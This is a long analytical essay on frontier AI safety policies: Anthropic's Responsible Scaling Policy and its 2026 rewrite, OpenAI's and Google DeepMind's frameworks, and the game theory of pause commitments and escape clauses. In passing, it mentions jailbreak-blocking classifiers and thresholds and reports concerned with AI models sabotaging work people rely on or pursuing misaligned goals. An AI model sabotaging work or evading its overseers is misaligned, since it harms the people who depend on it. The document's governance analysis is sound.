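Karnofsky, who advised on meeting the standard, believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like the RSP. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to solve jailbreaks. Deploying the classifiers then took cooperation from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them running cheaply. Other staff dealt with complaints about blocked questions, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. A public goal with the leadership's support helped settle arguments that might otherwise have left the protection full of gaps.

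Anthropic also says the policy led it to build its classifiers, and that some other companies have since built similar filters to block content related to biological weapons. The other companies may have followed Anthropic's example, or the filters may have been an obvious step that Anthropic would have taken without the policy. Karnofsky and Anthropic both have a stake in the policy's success, although Karnofsky was also arguing for major changes to it.

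He is much less sure ("pretty uncertain") that protecting against jailbreaks on this one subject deserved so much of the company's energy. Making a model highly resistant on a few topics might do less good than making it fairly resistant on many.

Karnofsky thought it was good that the policy made Anthropic build up its security team faster. But much of the work went into protecting weights, especially into limits on outbound traffic. He considered these a reasonable bet, but worried that they had drawn attention away from dull, general improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. He accepted some responsibility, because he had emphasised the security of weights in the past. People completed the measure that had been named, though it may not have been the best use of their time, which is a predictable drawback of naming safeguards in advance.

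### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard, calling the change a minor revision. The old footnote said the standard did not cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

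The timing led critics to accuse Anthropic of lowering the standard to fit the defences it had ready. An essay published on the day of the activation made a broader accusation in its title, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

Karnofsky's account partly supports both sides. He wrote that people had been confused about what the standard required. Some believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others had assumed that the standard didn't cover such employees, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without its limits on outbound traffic. If the second group was right about the intention, the new footnote only made it explicit.

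Outsiders had only the text to go by, though, and a footnote that excludes one narrow group of insiders implies that the standard covers the rest. On that reading, Anthropic did lower the standard shortly before it would have had to meet it. Under the old wording, the company might have had to delay Opus 4 or argue that its own engineers could not steal the model.

The amendment may not have added much to the actual risk. The ASL-3 standard is mainly meant to keep the weights away from terrorists and criminals, few of whom could recruit a skilled AI engineer. The two-person rule and the limits on outbound traffic also make theft harder for employees, even if the policy no longer requires complete protection against them. Anthropic also recorded the amendment publicly, so critics could see what had changed. Still, it is odd to call the change "minor" when employees are the people closest to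 the weights.

### ASL-4 and a standard nobody can meet

Anthropic wrote much less about what should come after ASL-3. In March 2025 it specified more precisely which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, including the ability to help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also described those safeguards in somewhat more detail. But in February 2026 it still called ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", and said this was deliberate.

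In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. That deadline was only as firm as the definition of an ASL-3 model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2024 and then never settled whether Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so the deadline never clearly arrived.

The difficulty was partly that Anthropic could see roughly what ASL-4 would demand but had no way to provide it. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of five security levels for model weights, based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states even when the theft is one of their top priorities. RAND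 concluded that level 5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

A company can therefore state a level 5 requirement clearly in one line, but its security team would learn very little from that line about what to do next. Karnofsky saw this happen at Anthropic, where the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared because the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". People could either try approaches that were unlikely to work and would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that they would not have to meet the requirement soon.

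He concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. This fits the record well as a description of what motivates people, but it has a serious drawback as a rule for writing safety policies, because the safeguards a company can achieve may not be the ones needed to address the danger. The gap between achievable and necessary safeguards is likely to be widest for the most capable models.

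Anthropic acknowledged this problem. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. In 2026, it instead turned the higher levels into recommendations for the whole industry. It also set itself the more modest goal of starting "moonshot" research into much stronger security, and reported in April that the projects had begun.

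### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more orderly than Anthropic's policy. It has a table that pairs every threshold with a response. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but has since begun to revise it.

At the High threshold, OpenAI mostly specifies required results rather than particular measures. Before release, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists measures that might achieve this, including training a model to refuse, monitoring users and checking their identities, but says the list is not definitive. Its security requirements are more specific and include multi-factor authentication, approval by several people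 for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents.

The table requires fewer safeguards for some risks than for others. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse as well as security controls, but one rated High for speeding up AI research needs only the security controls. High in that category means the model is as helpful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

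OpenAI's leadership decides what counts as "sufficiently". A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership can reject it or decide without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The 2023 framework had a somewhat more mechanical test, in which OpenAI would rerun its capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This is probably a better way to find weaknesses, but it gives outsiders less to check OpenAI's conclusion against.

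The level of protection can also change. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a critical-risk model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described this more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

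OpenAI defined no safeguards for the Critical threshold. In each of its three risk areas, it committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI would write the specification itself, it would have a large say in how long the halt lasted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was still defining stricter security requirements in August 2026, after it had found that its Astra model might have reached the threshold.

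Google DeepMind's first framework did not settle which safeguards each Critical Capability Level would require. A 2025 revision partly closed that gap by recommending a security level from RAND's scale for each capability level. For release, it asked for a safety case, a structured argument that the model's remaining risk is acceptable. The security recommendations are easier for an outsider to interpret than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", because RAND describes what each security level should withstand. A safety case, however, can rely on any safeguards that the company's own reviewers find convincing.

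OpenAI has also been moving towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make the practice official. It has since proposed that all leading developers show their safeguards are adequate at a series of shared thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal does not specify exactly where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Three years after the first policies, companies writing about their most capable future models still mostly promise results or promise to define the safeguards later.

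### Can a pause stand in for a plan?

Supporters of the planning critique see an undefined safeguard as an admission that the company doesn't know how to make a model safe if it has a capability the company itself considers dangerous. They object that the company keeps working towards that capability anyway.

The best reply is that the company does know what to do, because it will stop. The policy "If a model reaches this level, halt until we have adequate safeguards" doesn't solve the technical problem, but it covers every case, including the one where nobody ever invents the safeguards. Hubinger's "empty hole" relies on the same idea. Stopping may also be the most honest response for a company that would otherwise have to make up the details of its safeguards.

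This reply works only if the company would stop. Let r be the chance that the safeguard is ready in time, and c the chance that the company stops if it isn't. The chance that either the safeguard or the stop protects the public is r + (1 − r)c. The table uses invented numbers to compare a safeguard the company knows how to build, like the ASL-3 filters, with one it has yet to define.

| | Company stops 90% of the time (c = 0.9) | Company stops 20% of the time (c = 0.2) |
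|---|---|---|
| Well-specified safeguard (r = 0.9) | 99% | 92% |
| Undefined safeguard (r = 0.1) | 91% | 28% |

If the company is very likely to stop, leaving the safeguard undefined reduces protection surprisingly little. If it probably won't stop, a well-specified safeguard still protects well, but an undefined one hardly protects at all. People who trust the company and people who don't can therefore roughly agree about ASL-3 while disagreeing completely about ASL-4.

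The table makes undefined safeguards look better than they are, because it treats r and c as independent. A company that needs another month to finish a filter can stop for that month without losing much, but one waiting for level 5 security or a breakthrough in alignment might have to stop for years while its rivals carry on. So a company is least likely to keep its promise when safety depends almost entirely on that promise.

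The success of ASL-3 is also little evidence of whether Anthropic would have carried out the fallback pause, because its safeguards were ready when it wanted to release Opus 4, at least under the amended standard. The episode does show that a company can turn a vague promise into working protection in under two years when it has some idea of how to build that protection. Anthropic had no such idea for ASL-4, so the pause was the only definite part of the plan.

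## What makes a commitment hold

Anthropic's plan for models beyond ASL-3 was essentially a promise to stop, made years before the company might have to keep it. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends largely on what it stands to gain or lose at that point.

A developer commits itself by doing something now that makes it impossible, or at least difficult, to choose differently later. Intentions, predictions and policies are weaker, but easy to confuse with commitments. A developer that only intends to pause can freely change its mind. One that predicts it will pause, and then doesn't, has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise. A policy is a standing rule that its makers can revise.

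In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would release his captive if he could be sure the captive wouldn't go to the police. The captive promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the captive confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. He saw the same logic in a company's legal "right" to be sued, since few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

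In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took his example of a binding commitment from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. An AI company has a harder problem because the directors, managers and staff who would have to enforce its commitment often own shares and are tempted too. Elster had become more sceptical about applying the idea to groups by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he argued that people who write constitutions usually bind others rather than themselves, and that a society has little outside itself to enforce a commitment.

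Ulysses expects the song to change what he wants. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a good plan can fail even if nobody's aims change. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams to protect them. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the flood plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build there anyway. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best when the government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

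A promise to pause has the same weakness. The developer gets much of the benefit early, when the promise attracts cautious recruits, reassures officials and gives the security team a deadline. By the time a model reaches the trigger, the developer has already had those benefits and mostly stands to lose by pausing, especially since that model may be the most valuable one it has ever built.

### The condition for keeping a promise

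Once the trigger fires, a company that considers only its own interests will keep its promise if:

penalty for breaking it + harm to the company that waiting avoids > cost of delay

A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and that harm counts. But because a company can't lose more than it has, its loss is usually much smaller than the harm to everyone else.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $200 billion. Releasing a model before its safeguards are ready adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $2 trillion of damage and destroy the company. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of $20 billion for the world, including $2 billion for the company. Each month of delay costs the company $1 billion.

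If the safeguards need one more month, the company will wait even if it has promised nothing. If they need six months, it will wait only if the penalty for going ahead is more than $4 billion. If they need 18 months, the penalty has to exceed $16 billion, even though the delay still costs less than the harm it prevents. A promise that holds for a short pause can therefore fail for a long one.

A company can also strengthen its promise by making delay cheaper, which works even if nobody outside the company is willing to punish it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause in training, and to keep existing models available to its partners during the pause. By 2025, Anthropic also allowed interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model in one subject, if they gave the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards.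 If such preparations halved the monthly cost of delay in the example, a $4 billion penalty would support a 12-month pause instead of a six-month one.

A company can break its promise openly, break it secretly, or rewrite it first, and the relevant penalty is the smallest of the three. Suppose an open breach would cost $16 billion. If a secret breach had a one-in-eight chance of being discovered, its expected penalty would be $2 billion, and the company would keep the promise only for delays of up to four months. If secrecy were impossible but a rewrite cost $3 billion, the limit would be five months.

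### Which penalties survive a rewrite

Damage to reputation is the most obvious penalty for breaking a commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's promise to pause had raised the stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly led regulators to intervene. They did not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company admits that the risk is unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

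A company that rewrites a commitment instead of breaking it still does some damage to its reputation. When Anthropic dropped its promise in 2026, some people lost trust in it, and Mowshowitz devoted the first of two posts, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to questions such as how far it had broken its word. But Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative, became more positive after studying the new policy. A company that explains a rule change in advance can persuade some of its critics, but the same reasons will sound like excuses if it gives them after breaking the rule.

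Staff can object, speak publicly or resign. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic let employees report suspected violations anonymously, promised to set up protections against retaliation, and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If a company rewrites its policy, the reporting channel loses much of its value, because conduct that the new policy allows is no longer a violation. Employees can still resign, which could hurt a company that depends on a small number of researchers. But they may accept the change, particularly if a long pause would reduce the value of their shares.

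A board can dismiss a chief executive for ignoring the company's policy. At Anthropic, however, the board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If managers persuade the directors that a pause would be a mistake, the directors can approve a change to the rule, and the managers can then skip the pause without breaching the policy.

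Customers may do more to discourage a pause than to enforce one. Some would leave a company that broke a safety promise, but probably more would leave one whose models had fallen six months behind. A contract guaranteeing a large customer specific safeguards would be stronger, because the company couldn't escape it by publishing a new policy. In 2023 Anthropic used contracts to bind the companies that distributed its models, requiring them to follow the same or similar safety measures.

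The law can provide the most durable penalty, and Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that regulators might enforce if-then commitments. But if a law only requires a company to follow its own published policy, the company can avoid the penalty by rewriting the policy first. The penalty still applies if the law sets the required safeguards itself or limits when a company may weaken them.

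Rewriting a policy can be slow. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's 2026 revision a year before it took effect. But companies can make changes close to a deadline, as Anthropic did with its insider footnote eight days before activating ASL-3. In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical threshold, but said it expected to update the framework before any model got there. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model had neared that threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it.

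### Three games between two developers

Competition makes a promise harder to keep. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, a company that waits prevents less harm and probably loses more business. How much a conditional promise can help depends on what each developer wants the other to do.

The table shows three simple games in which each developer chooses whether to pause or continue. The first number in each pair is the developer's own payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher numbers are better.

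| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Unwilling rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| The developer pauses alone | 0, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| The developer continues alone | 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

In the assurance game, both developers prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. If its rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing. If its rival continues, the developer gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A developer that doesn't know what its rival will do should therefore pause only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

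An offer of "I pause if you do" can remove this fear if each side can see what the other is doing and restart quickly. Neither side needs a penalty to keep the deal, because breaking it would make both worse off. But an announcement alone is weak evidence that a developer will pause, because even one that planned to continue would gain from persuading its rival to pause, getting 3 instead of 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race (a payoff of 3 each instead of 1), but once one has paused, the other can get 4 by breaking the deal. The promise therefore has to be binding. Suppose a developer that continues while the other pauses faces a penalty of 2. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, so each developer now prefers to pause if the other does, which makes this an assurance game. The promise also has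 to be verifiable. With a penalty of 2, the chance of catching a breach must be above 50 percent to make cheating worse than pausing.

Repeated dealings can partly replace a formal penalty. If each developer would respond to a breach by never pausing again, a developer that cheated would gain 1 now and lose 2 in every later round. Cheating is therefore a net loss for any developer that values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. But the threat is weak if winning one round could decide the race, for example because the winner's model greatly speeds up work on the next model.

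No voluntary exchange of promises works with an unwilling rival. The rival gets 3 from the race and 2 from a joint pause, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforceable deal. Threatening to continue wouldn't help the developer either, for the same reason. Someone has to change the payoffs. If a government reduced the rival's payoff from continuing by more than 1, the rival would accept a binding agreement. To make it pause without an agreement, the reduction would have to exceed 2 if the rival expected the developer to pause, or 3 if it expected the developer to continue.

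People in the industry disagree about which model from game theory describes their competition. Anthropic's July 2026 policy described a collective action problem, in which responsible developers that pause leave those with the weakest protections to set the pace. That suggests developers might all gain from an agreement they could trust. But Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the prisoner's dilemma did not fit, because some companies close to the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would see it that way too, so his objection depends on whether those companies would also reject a pause that everyone kept. Karnofsky did not name the companies.

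OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change incentives and make monitoring easier. Better monitoring would help in a prisoner's dilemma, but only different incentives would move a rival that is unwilling to cooperate. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company hopes this will help developers establish a common measure of progress. Such a measure could help them check whether a rival has slowed down, if the rival reports honestly.

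A developer can get evidence of whether its rivals want a pause by offering them a verifiable joint pause with real penalties. A company that wants a pause but fears being cheated has good reason to accept. A rival that still refuses after negotiators have dealt with its objections to the terms probably prefers to keep racing.

### Escape clauses

A developer that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do risks the outcome worth 0 in all three games. An escape clause is meant to prevent this, but it also lets the developer abandon a promise just because it is inconvenient.

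METR's 2023 proposal set strict conditions for using the exit clause. A developer could continue scaling only if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

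That admission would embarrass a company, giving it a reason not to use the clause lightly. It might also alarm governments enough to act. In 2026, however, Karnofsky thought METR had, in its wording, overestimated both the evidence developers would have and politicians' willingness to act. If nobody reacts when a company says its own models are dangerous, the company loses very little by using the clause.

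In its first policy, Anthropic allowed a much narrower exception. It could imagine substantially loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, but only if AI would be useful in defending against that threat. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. In a separate footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous language models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

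Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. It had applied only when the other party was a clearly bad actor, but now it covered any frontier developer that had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle from then on.

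OpenAI's 2025 clause is stricter about evidence, because the rival must already have developed or released its model, whereas Anthropic could act on its expectation that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. It can therefore lower them to just above the rival's level, if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

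Both companies' clauses depend on judging how much risk one developer adds, which can mislead when several developers reason the same way. Suppose a careless company creates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and four others then relax their safeguards, each adding an independent 1 percent chance. Each of the four can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the total to about 6 percent.

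The original if-then commitment is conditional on capability: "If our model can do X, we will have safeguard Y." An escape clause adds a condition about rivals: "unless another developer has X without Y." A developer can test its own model for X, however imperfectly, but it usually knows much less about a rival's unreleased models and safeguards. The model's need for the safeguard also depends on its capability, even if a rival's conduct affects whether the developer is willing to adopt it. For example, a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon is still dangerous if another company sells a similar one.

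A promise can also become stricter in response to rivals. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if necessary to match its competitors' overall reduction of risk. This applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make strong arguments for safety. If there were five such competitors and each independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting this condition, there would be about a 33 percent chance that all five met it. Anthropic also promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, for as long as it believes the lead lasts. That promise is easier to keep because a company that is well ahead loses less by waiting.

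"I pause unless you continue" and "I continue unless you pause" lead to different results when developers are unsure what their rivals are doing. Under the first, an escape clause, a developer should keep its strict safeguards until it has evidence that a rival lacks them, while under the second, a promise to match rivals, it can go ahead until it has evidence that they are being careful. The results would be the same if everyone could see everyone else's safeguards. Williams and Freund note this change of baseline in Anthropic's policy, and it matters a great deal because AI companies keep their most advanced models secret.

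### Rules against discretion

Karnofsky first argues for flexibility on the grounds that people know little when they write the rules. Anthropic's first policy called for ASL-3 safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could replicate on its own. A year later, the company decided that these capabilities would not need those safeguards. If a model had shown them in the meantime, Anthropic could have been forced into an expensive response that the danger did not justify.

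Detailed rules can also discourage improvements. Anthropic replaced placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered stronger. In its 2024 review, it listed this change as a possible lapse because the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

Karnofsky also worried that people would follow only the letter of a rule they found unreasonable. At Anthropic, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not reached the next thresholds, or that safeguards were on track, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. A larger penalty for breaking a promise can therefore make companies test less honestly, because a company that denies reaching a threshold avoids both the pause and the penalty.

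He also worried that an unreasonable rule could discredit safety work. If a company paused alone on evidence that persuaded nobody else, it might look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. If it abandoned the rule instead, the public might conclude that safety promises are never serious.

These are real drawbacks, but discretion gives the decision back to the people with the most to gain from continuing. Kydland and Prescott's argument is especially a problem for a company that asks the public to trust its good intentions, because the government in their example also has good intentions. It still protects the houses, and people anticipate that it will. Likewise, rivals and officials who expect a developer to reconsider when the trigger is reached will give its promise little weight beforehand. Christiano's main worry in 2023, quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on responsible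 scaling policies and regulation*, was whether developers would adopt good policies and implement them effectively.

How much discretion a company should have depends partly on how large a loss a mistaken pause causes. Suppose a rule requires a pause whenever a trigger fires, and pausing is the right decision 70 percent of the time. Wrongly continuing causes a loss of 100, while a mistaken pause causes a loss of only 10, mostly in revenue. The rule then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. A company that used its own discretion and never paused by mistake would still do worse than the rule if it wrongly continued in more than about 4 percent of the cases that called for a pause.

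But if a mistaken pause loses 100 because a reckless rival takes the lead, the rule is the better choice only if the company would continue wrongly in more than 43 percent of those cases. Karnofsky's fear that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe therefore greatly affects the answer. Someone who thinks a mistaken pause mainly costs investors money should want a strict rule even if it is often wrong.

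A company can combine rules with discretion by setting minimum safeguards and leaving its managers free to do more. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to pause even if its policy doesn't require it. A company can also give the hardest decisions to people further from the business. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its risk report if the company relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead. Williams and Freund said Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework" under the present arrangement. They suggested also requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability and minimum spending on safety goals.

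Kydland and Prescott wanted rule changes to be slow and difficult except in an emergency. They suggested, among other things, that Congress set rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. An AI company could similarly require six months' public notice before any weakening of its safeguards took effect. In the earlier example, where a rewrite cost $3 billion, this would extend the longest pause the company would accept from five months to 11, because it would have to pause during the notice period anyway and would then gain from the rewrite only if the safeguards needed more than another five months. A company that saw the trigger coming could still give notice early, so the rule would work best against a sudden change of mind.

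## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the biggest change yet to its own rules. It took effect the same day, with no notice period for the public. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, said that colleagues could follow early discussion of such a change from January 2025, and that many had seen near-final drafts for at least three months.

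### What changed on 24 February

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards it didn't yet have. If interim measures couldn't give the same assurance, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the company had met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely, but it promised to write and rehearse procedures for a training pause.

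Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. It separated what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the stricter measures on its own.

| What a model can do | Version 2.2 required | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Anthropic's advice to the whole industry in version 3.0 |
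|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| Help expert teams make more advanced weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
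| Do the job of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, and a case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar case | Security and alignment projects, and published reports on risk | A strong argument covering states, malicious employees and the models themselves |
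| Sabotage work that people rely on it for | No threshold | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund point out, it did not weaken any safeguard it already had. They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with the cyberattack capabilities it had been assessing, without explaining why.

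The entry-level researcher threshold was probably the closest to being reached. On 10 February, Anthropic still concluded, with some difficulty, that Opus 4.6 had not reached it. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. This probably didn't save it from a pause, because it already had the required security in place and had begun publishing reports on sabotage risk. But Anthropic no longer has to argue that it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The thresholds with the most demanding requirements were those for advanced weapons and dramatically faster research.

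### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Since April the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no rule requires it. In the July wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but an outsider can't tell from this when it would pause.

The company also rewrote the AI research threshold in both April and July. Version 3.0 had set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example,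 a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Progress counts only if it is twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that progress in that period was ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold as easy ideas ran out, but AI systems keep it at ninefold. The systems have doubled the speed of progress, since two threefold gains in a year make a ninefold gain, but the company hasn't reached the threshold unless the systems could also replace its research staff. Anthropic chose this reading deliberately because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is some evidence that this hasn't begun. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its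 research well before reaching the threshold.

### The reasons, and whether people could have foreseen them

Anthropic's announcement gave three reasons for the change, which were the grey zone, the political climate, and safeguards it could not achieve alone. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more emphasis on how rivals would respond to a pause and how the old promise was affecting Anthropic's judgement. He described the change mainly as a way to fix design flaws. In his view, the company's current models did not pose a high risk of catastrophe, and the loss of hope in regulation was not recent.

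Because of the grey zone, Anthropic couldn't show other companies and governments that its models were dangerous, so the thresholds failed to persuade them. But the grey zone doesn't explain why Anthropic had to loosen its own rules, since version 2.2 already treated models it was unsure about as having crossed the threshold. Doubt became a serious problem because the next safeguards were so expensive. METR warned in 2023 that the scheme depended on accurate evaluations, so people could have foreseen this weakness, though not how long the doubt would last.

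Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could build alone. By 2026, US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." The mistake was understandable, because the first policy came out weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI, when, as Karnofsky recalls, the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak.

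But Anthropic can influence politics as well as react to it. Williams and Freund argue that if the company believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for regulation harder than it has. Mowshowitz complains that Dario Amodei has rarely described the situation with the urgency that such a change of plan implies. Nobody knows how much a stronger campaign would have achieved.

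The most foreseeable of Anthropic's reasons was that some safeguards were unreachable. Karnofsky supported the original policies even though he believed that, if powerful AI arrived soon, companies could not protect their model weights from states in time. He expected people to work something out later. Anthropic's example also somewhat overstates the difficulty. It cited RAND's statement that level 5 security is not currently possible, but version 3.0 of its policy recommends roughly level 4 for both of the thresholds with demanding safeguards. Version 2.2, however, warned that dramatically faster research might need more than level 4.

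The fallback pause existed for cases where a safeguard was difficult to build, so that difficulty is a reason to drop the promise only if waiting would itself do harm.

Much of Anthropic's case therefore depends on how its rivals would behave. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. The company argues that a responsible developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research while the least careful developers set the pace. In 2023, Campos predicted that companies would say they had to stay at the frontier for the sake of safety. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Karnofsky may be right that some rivals would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But the old policy had an escape clause for such rivals, so Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the clause if it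 had to.

Karnofsky had two replies to this. The first was that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one listing safeguards they could realistically build and the other listing what the policy required. The second was that if Anthropic invoked the clause and nobody outside the company was alarmed, other developers would learn that they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to call its own contribution to the risk small even when it wasn't.

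These are good objections to relying on the clause, but the clause also limited Anthropic, because it applied only if a less careful rival was moving ahead. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

### Pressure to find that models fall short

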